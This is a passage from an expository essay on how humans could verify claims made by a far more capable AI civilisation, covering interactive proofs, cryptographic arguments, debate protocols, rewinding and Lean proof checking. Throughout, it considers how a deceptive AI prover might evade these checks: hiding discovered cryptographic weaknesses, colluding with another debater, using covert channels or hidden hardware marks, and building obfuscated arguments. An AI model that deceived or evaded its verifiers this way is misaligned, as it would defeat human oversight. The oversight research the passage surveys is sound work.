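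This greatly strengthens premise 1 for exactly stated questions. If the prover cooperates, a verifier can check that something is absent about as well as it can check that something is present. The theorem also implies that no single prover, however clever, can convince a quick verifier of the answer to a question outside PSPACE. If one could, a computer with modest memory could answer the question without a prover by working out, message by message, the best that any prover could do.

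An AI's computing power is limited, however. For a formula with 100 variables, an honest prover may have to add up all 2¹⁰⁰ settings. At a billion billion settings a second, that would take about 40,000 years. An AI could be telling the truth about its control program and still be unable to prove it this way.

### Proofs that a real prover can produce

Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum tackled this problem in 2008 with what researchers now call *doubly efficient* proofs. "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", their paper, is named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. In these proofs, an honest prover does the computation plus a manageable amount of extra work, and the verifier does far less work than the computation requires.

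Their method treats a computation as a network of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, in layers. The prover first states the output. A sum-check turns that claim into one about the layer below, another turns that into a claim about the next layer, and so on down to the inputs, which the verifier has. If the network has *S* operations in *d* layers and the input has length *n*, the costs are roughly:

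- for the verifier, (*n* + *d*) × a fixed power of log *S*
- for the prover, a fixed power of *S*, which Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler later reduced to about *S* × log *S*.

Suppose the AI civilisation calculates how to route power across its grid from a million meter readings, using *S* = 10¹⁵ operations in 1,000 layers. Log₂ *S* is about 50. If the verifier's factor were 50 squared, it would need about 2.5 billion steps, which a phone could do in seconds. But some computations are long chains in which each step depends on the result of the one before. The number of layers is then close to the number of operations, and checking takes the verifier at least as much work as doing the computation.

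Rewriting the certificate is another way to save the verifier work. One false line can invalidate an ordinary proof of a million lines, and a reader who checks ten random lines will almost certainly miss it. A *probabilistically checkable proof* is encoded so that any error spreads over much of the text, much as changing one value of a low-degree polynomial forces changes in almost all the others. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, building on work by Arora and Shmuel Safra, proved that a prover can rewrite any NP certificate this way. The verifier then reads only a fixed number of bits at random positions, however long the certificate is. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects it at least half the time. Forty independent readings reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 1 in 2⁴⁰.

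The prover has to write down every bit before it learns which ones the verifier will read. Otherwise, it could invent bits that looked right. The verifier therefore has to hold the whole text, which can be much longer than the original certificate, even though it will read almost none of it.

### Two provers in separate rooms

A second prover can stop the first from making up its answers. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Wigderson proposed that a verifier question two provers separately, as detectives question two suspects in separate rooms. The provers can agree on any story beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin.

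Suppose the provers claim that a square floor with 2¹⁰⁰ tiles along each side can be laid without breaking a short list of rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. A complete plan would list about 10⁶⁰ tiles, far too many for anyone to store. A single prover could invent a suitable tile each time the verifier asked about a square. But if the verifier sometimes asks both provers about the same square, they will contradict each other unless both answer from one plan. The verifier can then test that plan like a probabilistically checkable proof, using an encoding that spreads every error widely.

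Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that this works for all of *NEXP*, the class of questions whose certificates may be exponentially long. Theorists write the result as MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proofs. NEXP is known to be larger than NP, and most theorists believe it is also larger than PSPACE. The verifier is no more capable than before and can check these additional questions only because it keeps the provers apart.

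The provers might also share entangled quantum particles, which give correlated measurements even when no signal passes between them. This could help them coordinate their lies, but a verifier can also use the correlations to set harder tests. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that MIP* = RE, where the star means that the provers share entanglement. *RE* is the class of questions, such as whether a program halts, for which a computer with unlimited time would confirm every true "yes". Two entangled provers could therefore convince a quick verifier that a program halts, even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe. They could not do the same for every program that runs forever, so absence is again harder to prove than presence. The theorem puts no limit on the provers' computing power or on how much entanglement they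 share, so it is far from a practical inspection method.

Two AI provers could be copies of one model, as long as the copies cannot communicate while answering. Unlike the agents in a debate, they need not be opponents, and the theorems hold even if they try to deceive the verifier together.

### When soundness depends on what the prover cannot do

All the protocols above have *statistical soundness*, which means that the stated chance of error holds against any prover, whatever it can compute. In strict usage, only such protocols are *proofs*. An *argument* has only *computational soundness*, which means that it protects the verifier only if the prover can't solve some problem that the designers believe to be hard.

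People use arguments because they can be very short and need no conversation. A common design starts with a probabilistically checkable proof. Instead of handing over the whole proof, the prover computes a short fingerprint of it with a *hash function*, which should make it infeasible for anyone to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The verifier asks for a few bits of the proof, and the prover supplies them with evidence that they match the fingerprint. A prover that could find two texts with the same fingerprint could change its answers after hearing the questions, and so could prove false claims.

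Many arguments also do without the verifier's questions. The prover calculates the "random" positions by hashing its own earlier messages, so anyone can check the argument later, but a liar gets unlimited attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of success, a liar working alone needs about a trillion attempts, which a data centre can easily make, whereas a live verifier would allow only one. Designers therefore have to set a much smaller chance of success per attempt, and how small depends on the prover's computing power.

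Attacks found with AI in 2026 show how uncertain such assumptions are. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a full attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to check, since anyone can run the code for a few hours and see it recover keys from a weaker version of the scheme.

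In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the regular many-dimensional grids of points behind the newest encryption standards. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptography group CIRG, concludes that the attack is far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. However, as the structured components get larger, the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible, and CIRG expects improvements soon. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. Szeider points out that the refutation undercuts every proof of hardness that assumed the hypothesis.

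The most serious findings were weaknesses in current cryptography, which Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. In a joint statement, the companies said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately and that these "have always existed", but they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026). US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive networks to change their encryption faster (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

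Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Neither company has confirmed this. If the inference is right, it affects several widely used argument systems, which depend on elliptic curves of about that size. A prover that could break those curves could produce arguments for false statements that would pass every check.

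Cryptographers disagree about how worrying this is. Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 1985 definition, welcomes the attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she argues that confidence should come from surviving rigorous scrutiny and adapting to what it finds. Green similarly argued in July (quoted in Willison, 2026) that AI has become good at finding weaknesses at a convenient time, because the world is already replacing its old encryption, unless AI undermines every hard problem or we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt.

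In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) suggests relying more on hash functions, which have fewer patterns for an AI to exploit than structured lattices. He helped invent STARKs, a kind of argument built on hash functions, and runs a company that sells the technology. The lattice findings partly support his suggestion, because Anthropic's attack exploits the lattices' structure and its other results strengthened the case for lattices without that structure. But Claude also improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, which, like hash functions, has little of the structure that makes lattices vulnerable.

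Scrutiny works best when the defenders are about as able as the attackers. In 2026 the people testing the systems had the strongest AI models and told governments what they found. A weaker party facing an AI civilisation would have neither advantage. The prover could find a weakness that no human-controlled tool could detect, and it would have good reason to keep it secret. The verifier would keep receiving valid-looking arguments, with no sign that they had become worthless. Surviving every attack by the models of 2026 is only weak evidence that a hash function would survive a much more capable mind.

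Sum-check and the graph test do not have this weakness. They would still work if P = NP and the prover could break every code. A weaker party that has a choice should therefore use a proof for the terms that matter most, even though a proof requires live interaction and usually more work. The party can use arguments for claims where it could tolerate a mistake, or combine several arguments that depend on different hard problems, so that a liar has to break all of them.

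### What the verifier still has to supply

The theorems hold only if the prover can't predict the verifier's random choices. In the sensor example, a prover that knew the first pick would be 1 could claim a total of 4, send 2*x* + 1 and answer truthfully from then on with no risk of being caught. In sum-check, the verifier can reveal each pick once the prover has committed to an expression, but in the graph test it must keep the coin toss secret until the prover answers. A computer's random number generator may depend on cryptography that an AI could break, which would turn a proof back into an argument. Humans could toss coins instead. A hundred picks from a field of about 2⁶¹ numbers would take about 6,100 tosses, or roughly a day's work.

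The verifier must also run the check as written. Chips built by the AI civilisation might accept any claim with a hidden mark in it. Sum-check takes so little computation that people have good defences against this. They could repeat the check on several old computers of different makes, or a patient group could do the few hundred multiplications of 19-digit numbers by hand. Checks with billions of steps can't be done by hand, so they depend much more on who made the hardware.

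Two provers must be unable to communicate. Locking two computers in separate rooms is poor protection, because an AI may know of a channel its guards have missed. The speed of light offers better protection. If two human stations 300 kilometres apart send their questions at the same moment, a signal needs about a millisecond to travel between them. An answer that arrives sooner cannot depend on the question at the other station, wherever the provers are. The provers would have to do the long computations beforehand and look up their answers, and humans would have to control both stations and keep the questions secret until they sent them. None of these precautions is necessary with a single prover.

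Finally, the parties need an exact statement of the computation and its inputs. The AI civilisation could prove that it had calculated the human share of power correctly from a million meter readings, and the proof would be sound even if half the readings were false. It could prove that no sensor reading makes a given control program cut the supply, but not that it had installed that program. There is no formula to add up for the ban on weapons, because writing one would require first finding out what every factory, tunnel and asteroid contains.

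## When the check depends on human judgement

Suppose the AI civilisation also promises to treat humans fairly. It runs an office that decides human claims for land, medical care and compensation, and last year the office made 1,024 rulings. No formula can settle whether a ruling is fair, but a person who reads the file can usually form a view. Premise 2 might still hold for this term if a small number of such judgements were enough.

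Theorists model the person as an oracle that a program can consult as one of its steps. "Show every ruling to a person and count the ones they call unfair" is an exact instruction, even though nobody could write out how the person decides. Humans could carry it out themselves for 1,024 rulings, but for a billion they would have to let the AI report the count and then check it with far fewer judgements.

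### Why the earlier proofs fail

Sum-check works because a formula has values even at points such as *x* = 4, which no sensor can read. A person can judge whether a ruling is fair if the office heard the claimant (1) or refused to (0), but not if the hearing counts as 4, so the verifier would have nothing to compare with the prover's last claim.

A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* traces this result to work from 1994, which also showed that the theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs can fail when the parties have an oracle. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that MIP = NEXP does not relativise either. They explain that IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP hold again if the parties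 can query the oracle at the extra points that sum-check uses, but that people can't answer questions about those points.

In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied verification with a single prover and a *random oracle*, whose answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses. They proved that for some computations with *t* steps, the verifier has no real shortcut, because the number of questions it must ask the oracle grows in proportion to *t*. This holds even if the verifier can talk to the prover and the prover's computing power is assumed to be limited.

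The claim "an even number of last year's rulings were unfair" shows why. If a single ruling changed from fair to unfair, the claim would change from true to false. A verifier that asks people about 100 of the 1,024 rulings has a 90 per cent chance of missing that one. It therefore can't reliably tell the real office from an imaginary one that differs only in whether that ruling was fair. A dishonest prover can say whatever an honest prover would say about the imaginary office.

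Human judgement is more predictable than a random oracle. Someone who has judged one eviction can often guess what people will think of a similar one, and the theorem does not rule out methods that exploit such patterns. But the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Chen and colleagues, holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reason, according to Guan and colleagues, is that nobody knows what abilities future AI will have. A method that relied on a pattern in human opinion could fail against an AI that understood the pattern better than the method's designers did.

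### Two provers who want each other to lose

Debate works with an oracle because the judge never has to ask about an impossible case. Irving and colleagues proved that a debate with a quick judge can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play as well as possible. These questions have the form "is there a statement such that, for every reply, there is a statement such that …". The debaters supply the statements and replies, and the judge checks only the end of the exchange. The proof still works if that check requires asking a person about one real ruling.

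Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting the prime numbers below some limit, and the same procedure can count unfair rulings. Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many of 1,024 rulings were unfair. Alice says 12, but the true number is 13 and she has left out ruling 700. In each round, Alice states the number of unfair rulings in each half of the disputed range. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to her previous claim, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

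| Round | Disputed rulings | Alice's claim | First half | Second half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 12 | 5 | 7 | second half |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 7 | 3 | 4 | first half |
| 3 | 513–768 | 3 | 2 | 1 | second half |
| 4 | 641–768 | 1 | 1 | 0 | first half |
| … | | | | | |
| 10 | 699–700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | second half |

After round 10, only ruling 700 is in dispute. A person reads the file and says the ruling was unfair, so Alice loses. The judge has done ten additions and asked for one human judgement. A billion rulings would take 30 rounds but still need only one human judgement. If Alice's counts are all correct, Bob can't win, because whichever counts he disputes, he ends at a ruling she has described correctly.

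The procedure requires Bob to know which half contains the error, so he has to be about as good as Alice at predicting what people would say about each ruling. Irving and colleagues ensure this during training by having one model play both sides. They warn that if Alice is much stronger, she may be able to tell lies that Bob can't refute. Humans facing an AI civilisation would need a Bob as strong as the AIs. If they had one they could trust, it would be one of their own tools, and much of the capability gap would be gone.

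A rival group of AIs might play Bob's part instead, but at least one debater has to want the truth to come out. Irving and colleagues make the debate a contest that only one side can win, and they advise against rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, because the two could then agree on a lie. That works when the debaters care only about winning. Two AI factions that both wanted the disputed land could gain more by agreeing that the rulings were fair than either could by winning the debate.

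Even a strong and honest Bob has to persuade the judge, so debate also depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues list several reasons to doubt this. The judge may already believe the lie, and Bob's reply may rest on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Some conclusions also depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together, while a debate follows only one line of argument. The example above avoids this problem because addition combines the evidence perfectly, but people don't add up reasons for and against a policy that way.

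### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could find Alice's error because he could judge every ruling for himself, but a cleverer Alice would build an argument whose error he can't find. In late 2019 a team at OpenAI looked for ways for people to get correct answers from experts in unfamiliar fields (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). In 2020 Beth Barnes, a member of that team, described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments arose in experiments without anyone planning them.

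Their example uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice still claims it is prime. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. Bob knows she is lying, but he can't tell which range contains a factor without factoring the number. For a 2048-bit number, he would have to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row. Here, the judge could run the quick test and ignore the debate, but an argument that a policy is fair may have no such test.

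*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time. Bob points to a step, and the judge checks only that one. If the argument has *T* steps, an honest debater does work roughly proportional to *T* × log *T* and can beat even an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice could no longer claim the large number is prime, because she would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions.

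This excludes many honest arguments too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to making a programmer document all code so fully that the documentation already answers any criticism a reviewer might make. The method covers only conclusions that people could have checked themselves, given enough time to read. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that a very powerful AI may reach conclusions for which no such written argument exists. More of the AI's conclusions are likely to be of this kind as the capability gap widens.

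People also disagree with one another, so the protocol has to deal with chance. Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 that if an argument involves many chance events, a liar can choose each outcome so that every step looks plausible but the outcomes together are very improbable. In the later protocol, Alice states the probability that a person would call a ruling fair, say 0.75. Alice and Bob then each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop anything before the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Since 0.3 is below 0.75, the argument continues as if the person had said "fair". Neither debater can steer the result. If Bob disputes the figure of 0.75, the judge asks many people and compares their answers with it.

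The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be huge. It depends on *K*, which measures how far the final result can move when the oracle's answers shift slightly. Even for *K* = 1, when a shift of one percentage point moves the result by at most one point, the paper's formula gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the judge has to measure the probability to within about a sixth of a percentage point. A more careful proof might reduce the number of judgements considerably.

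### Letting Bob be unsure

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 reply to obfuscated arguments, Bob has the easier job of saying how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says the conclusion is false and each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his figure is too low or too high.

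If she says "too low", she wins 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. The claim is true nine times in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" does no better. A liar therefore can't profit from a flaw that she can't find herself. In the full protocol, Alice then splits the claim she picked into smaller ones, and the debate continues until a person can judge what is left.

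The rules are harder on an honest Alice, because Bob can express doubt about many true claims at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee her a win only if her argument is *stable*, which means that a little doubt about each claim can't add up to a lot of doubt about the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, up to a sixth of all the studies could be worthless without changing the majority, so the conclusion is fairly stable. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct, so it loses some completeness but remains sound.

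The guarantees are also weak in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability by a number *ρ*. If each claim is wrong with probability *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. For the drug studies, *ρ* is 4. After *d* rounds of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1 ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1). With *ρ* = 4 and ten rounds, that is about one four-millionth of a point, which would be very hard to tell from zero. Bob's work grows as *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each round. This factor is about 1,500 for three claims and more than ten billion for ten.

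The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and the new version dates from July 2026. Anyone who relied on the original theorem before then would have had a guarantee that nobody had proved. A weaker party should be wary of relying on a new proof of soundness for its safety, particularly if the stronger party is better at finding mistakes in it.

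### One prover and a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the need for an honest Bob by restricting claims to *robust* computations, in which changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers can't change the result. The theorem of Barbara and colleagues doesn't apply to these, since it uses computations in which a single answer matters.

Suppose the AI civilisation promises that people would call no more than 5 per cent of its rulings unfair, when the true figure is 8 per cent. To appear compliant, the office would have to misreport at least 3 per cent of all its rulings. If humans judged 300 rulings at random and compared their answers with the office's list, the chance of missing every false entry would be about 1 in 9,000. This holds whether there are a thousand rulings or a billion, as long as the office hands over its list before it learns which rulings people will judge.

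Ordinary sampling is enough for that example. Chen and colleagues' protocols are for cases where the questions depend on earlier answers. For example, whether an appeal was fair may depend on whether the first ruling was. The prover first sends short *checksums* of its answers, so it can't change them later to suit the verifier's questions. It then proves that it worked out each question correctly from the earlier answers, and people check only a sample of the answers.

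Robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement because, as Chen and colleagues argue, people make mistakes, and a result that depended on every answer being right would mean little. Drafters can make a term more robust, for instance by having several people judge each case and taking the majority view, but they can't make every term robust. If the office's true rate were 5.1 per cent, it would have to misreport only about one ruling in a thousand, and 300 checks would probably miss that. "Do not kill anyone" is even less robust, because one case among billions decides whether the AI has kept its promise. Humans can therefore check that they are treated fairly on the whole much more easily than they can check that the AI never does them serious harm.

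Chen and colleagues also have a one-query method for oracles that do have values at the extra points. They suggest it could suit a database, which people can extend into a polynomial. The method is an argument rather than a proof. It might still help humans check what an AI concludes from public records, but it doesn't help with a term that depends on what people think.

In October 2026 Guan and colleagues found a more efficient way to check robust computations. People who run an AI model on their own computer can save its state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask another. The model has no memory of the first question when it answers the second, so it can't adapt its second answer to the first question. This *rewinding* gives the verifier much the same advantage as questioning suspects in separate rooms, but with a single prover. The protocol uses no cryptography and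 is sound even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

Guan and colleagues tested it using the same kind of image classifier that judged the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. Their largest computation queried the classifier 67 million times. The verifier typically needed about 76 queries to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to one in a trillion. For the largest computation, verification took an eighth of the time that running everything directly would have taken. However, 76 spot checks give that much confidence only if about 30 per cent of the answers could be wrong without changing the result. A term with a 3 per cent margin would need about 900 checks.

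Rewinding works only if the verifier controls the machine that the prover runs on. Guan and colleagues stress that it fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind. A company that trains a model can usually meet this condition, but a party to a treaty often can't, because an AI civilisation that runs on its own computers has no reason to let humans pause and restore it. It might agree to send a model, along with the year's files, to answer questions on its behalf on a sealed computer run by humans. The humans would need to have built that computer themselves, and even then the model could only defend the files it came with.

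### How well people judge

All these protocols take human judgement as the standard of what is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who may make mistakes while checking. In its protocol, the person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, so every extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If people wrongly found fault with an honest report of a ruling 1 per cent of the time, an honest office would pass 300 checks in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. Humans would have to tolerate a few failures or ask more people to look at each one, and a dishonest office could exploit that tolerance to get some false reports accepted.

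Even a short step can be hard to judge without the rest of the argument. Zhang and colleagues also recall a 2020 experiment in which William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

Early tests of debate had mixed results. Debate helped judges most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so part of the benefit came from the debaters quoting useful passages. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the benefit was small or absent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment closer to a weaker party's situation. The researchers recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific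 and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate about the two statements or took part in another procedure, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered the judge's questions, there was no real change in accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

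The improvement from debate is encouraging, because the judges were not experts and half of them began with the wrong idea. But 57.6 per cent is a poor score on a question with two possible answers, and with only about 100 judges in each group, it could be the result of guessing. Voting helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues combined judges into small groups and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. When judges talked to each other after reading the debate, their accuracy did not improve.

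Carro and colleagues also ensured that two of debate's assumptions held. The debaters were equally able, and one always argued for the truth. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether lies are harder to tell than to refute. Neither debater had been trained to win debates, and the researchers note that such models have been trained to be truthful. A model that had practised deceiving human judges might have argued the false side more successfully.

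### How well weaker AIs judge

Humans might let AI models they trust do the judging, even if those models are weaker than the one being examined. The results with AI judges are less encouraging. In the same study, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When several copies of one model discussed a case, copies in the minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than copies with the wrong answer abandoned theirs. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

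In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a weaker AI judge a stronger one. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a critic of the same strength said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judged the answer. The problems had known solutions, so the researchers could score the judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong answers. Hearing from the critic as well as the solver, rather than the solver alone, raised that score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. In one of those three pairs, the stronger model could solve 62.5 per cent of the problems and the judge only 12.5 per cent.

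For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic said without checking it. In the pairs where the critic helped, it gave the judge something to check, such as an input that made the program fail. This supports Christiano's view that people can usually confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement added no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to questions without a known answer, such as whether a ruling is fair.

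A chain of judges might cover a larger gap. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such chains would succeed in four games. They measured ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 per cent. With a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in a game of hidden identities, 10.0 per cent when the task was to find a backdoor in a program, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. Elasky and colleagues, who summarise this work, add that all four rates fall as the overseen system gets stronger. Humans who could tolerate very few failures would need a gap much smaller than 400 points.

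Judging the quality of research is more like judging fairness than finding a bug, because no test settles the matter. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77 per cent of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. AI had improved greatly at mathematics and programming over those months, so progress on checkable tasks need not bring progress in judgement. If people agree with the experts in only about three cases out of four, the standard used to score the models also depends on whom one asks.

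Human checkers sometimes mark an AI's correct answer wrong. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 of the final answers right. The researchers had first marked several of those answers wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. People could settle those disagreements by rechecking the calculations.

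They could not do that if the AI office told them that they had misjudged 40 of its rulings. The office might have noticed something important in the files that people missed, or it might just have learned which arguments people find convincing. People can't use debate or spot checks to find out which, because in both methods the correct answer is whatever people end up believing. Humans could protect themselves by having panels judge a random sample of rulings before the office comments on them. But they would then give up the AI's help with the complicated cases, where they are most likely to be wrong.

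## Checking AI proofs that people cannot follow

People can settle a mathematical dispute with an AI without relying on anyone's opinion if somebody writes the argument out in full. Until recently, doing so was rarely practical for hard problems. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the failure of human supervision with a mediocre mathematician overseeing an AI that claims a novel proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician has no correct proof to compare it with and cannot foresee what might be wrong. Kim and colleagues thought people could eventually align such systems, but not with the methods of the time.

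The zeta function is a formula that encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from a family that is easy to describe. Finding zeros on the line cannot prove the hypothesis, however many are found, because an undiscovered zero could still lie off it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over several months. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that he published no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He instead released about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of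 mathematics, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement. Nobody had read the proof, and the mediocre mathematician could have run the same checks on a large enough computer.

### How a proof kernel works

The *proof kernel* is the small program in a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each formal proof. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that each one applies a rule from a fixed list. The switch puzzle has five rules, but proving it unsolvable takes only one rule of reasoning. If one line offers "switch on" as an option and another offers "switch off" for the same switch, the rule removes both and joins the remaining options into a new line.

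| Line | Statement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | *x* is on | rules 1 and 4 |
| 7 | *z* is on | rule 2 and line 6 |
| 8 | *y* is off | rule 3 and line 7 |
| 9 | *y* is on or *z* is off | rule 5 and line 6 |
| 10 | *y* is on | lines 7 and 9 |
| 11 | nothing is left, so no setting works | lines 8 and 10 |

A kernel for these proofs looks up the two earlier lines, applies the rule and compares the result with the new line. It does not need any information about why the prover chose those lines. A programmer could write the kernel in a page of code, and that code could check a proof of 17 million lines. A cleverer proof may take more time and memory to check, but it applies the same rule to a better choice of lines, so the kernel does not get longer or harder to inspect.

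Lean's kernel has more rules than this but works similarly. People and AIs write Lean code at a much higher level, and Lean translates it into the kernel's minimal language, as Srinivas and Carneiro (2024) explain on Lean's forum. The translation programs can contain mistakes, but LambdaClass points out in *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* that a correct kernel would still reject any invalid proof they produced. The kernel's rules are close to ordinary mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites a 1997 result that translates set theory into a system like Lean's, and a version of that system back into a slightly strengthened set theory.

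Producing formal proofs used to be the laborious part. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the AI had to turn a known argument into Lean code, which took 13 million lines.

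### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how much weight to give the phrase "checked in Lean". His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially when an AI has written it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
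3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't match the actual theorem. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. His version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

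People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the statement had covered only multiples of 4 for *n*, it would be true, and Fermat's argument for the fourth power would prove it. Lean would accept the proof, and somebody who didn't read the statement might think the whole theorem had been proved.

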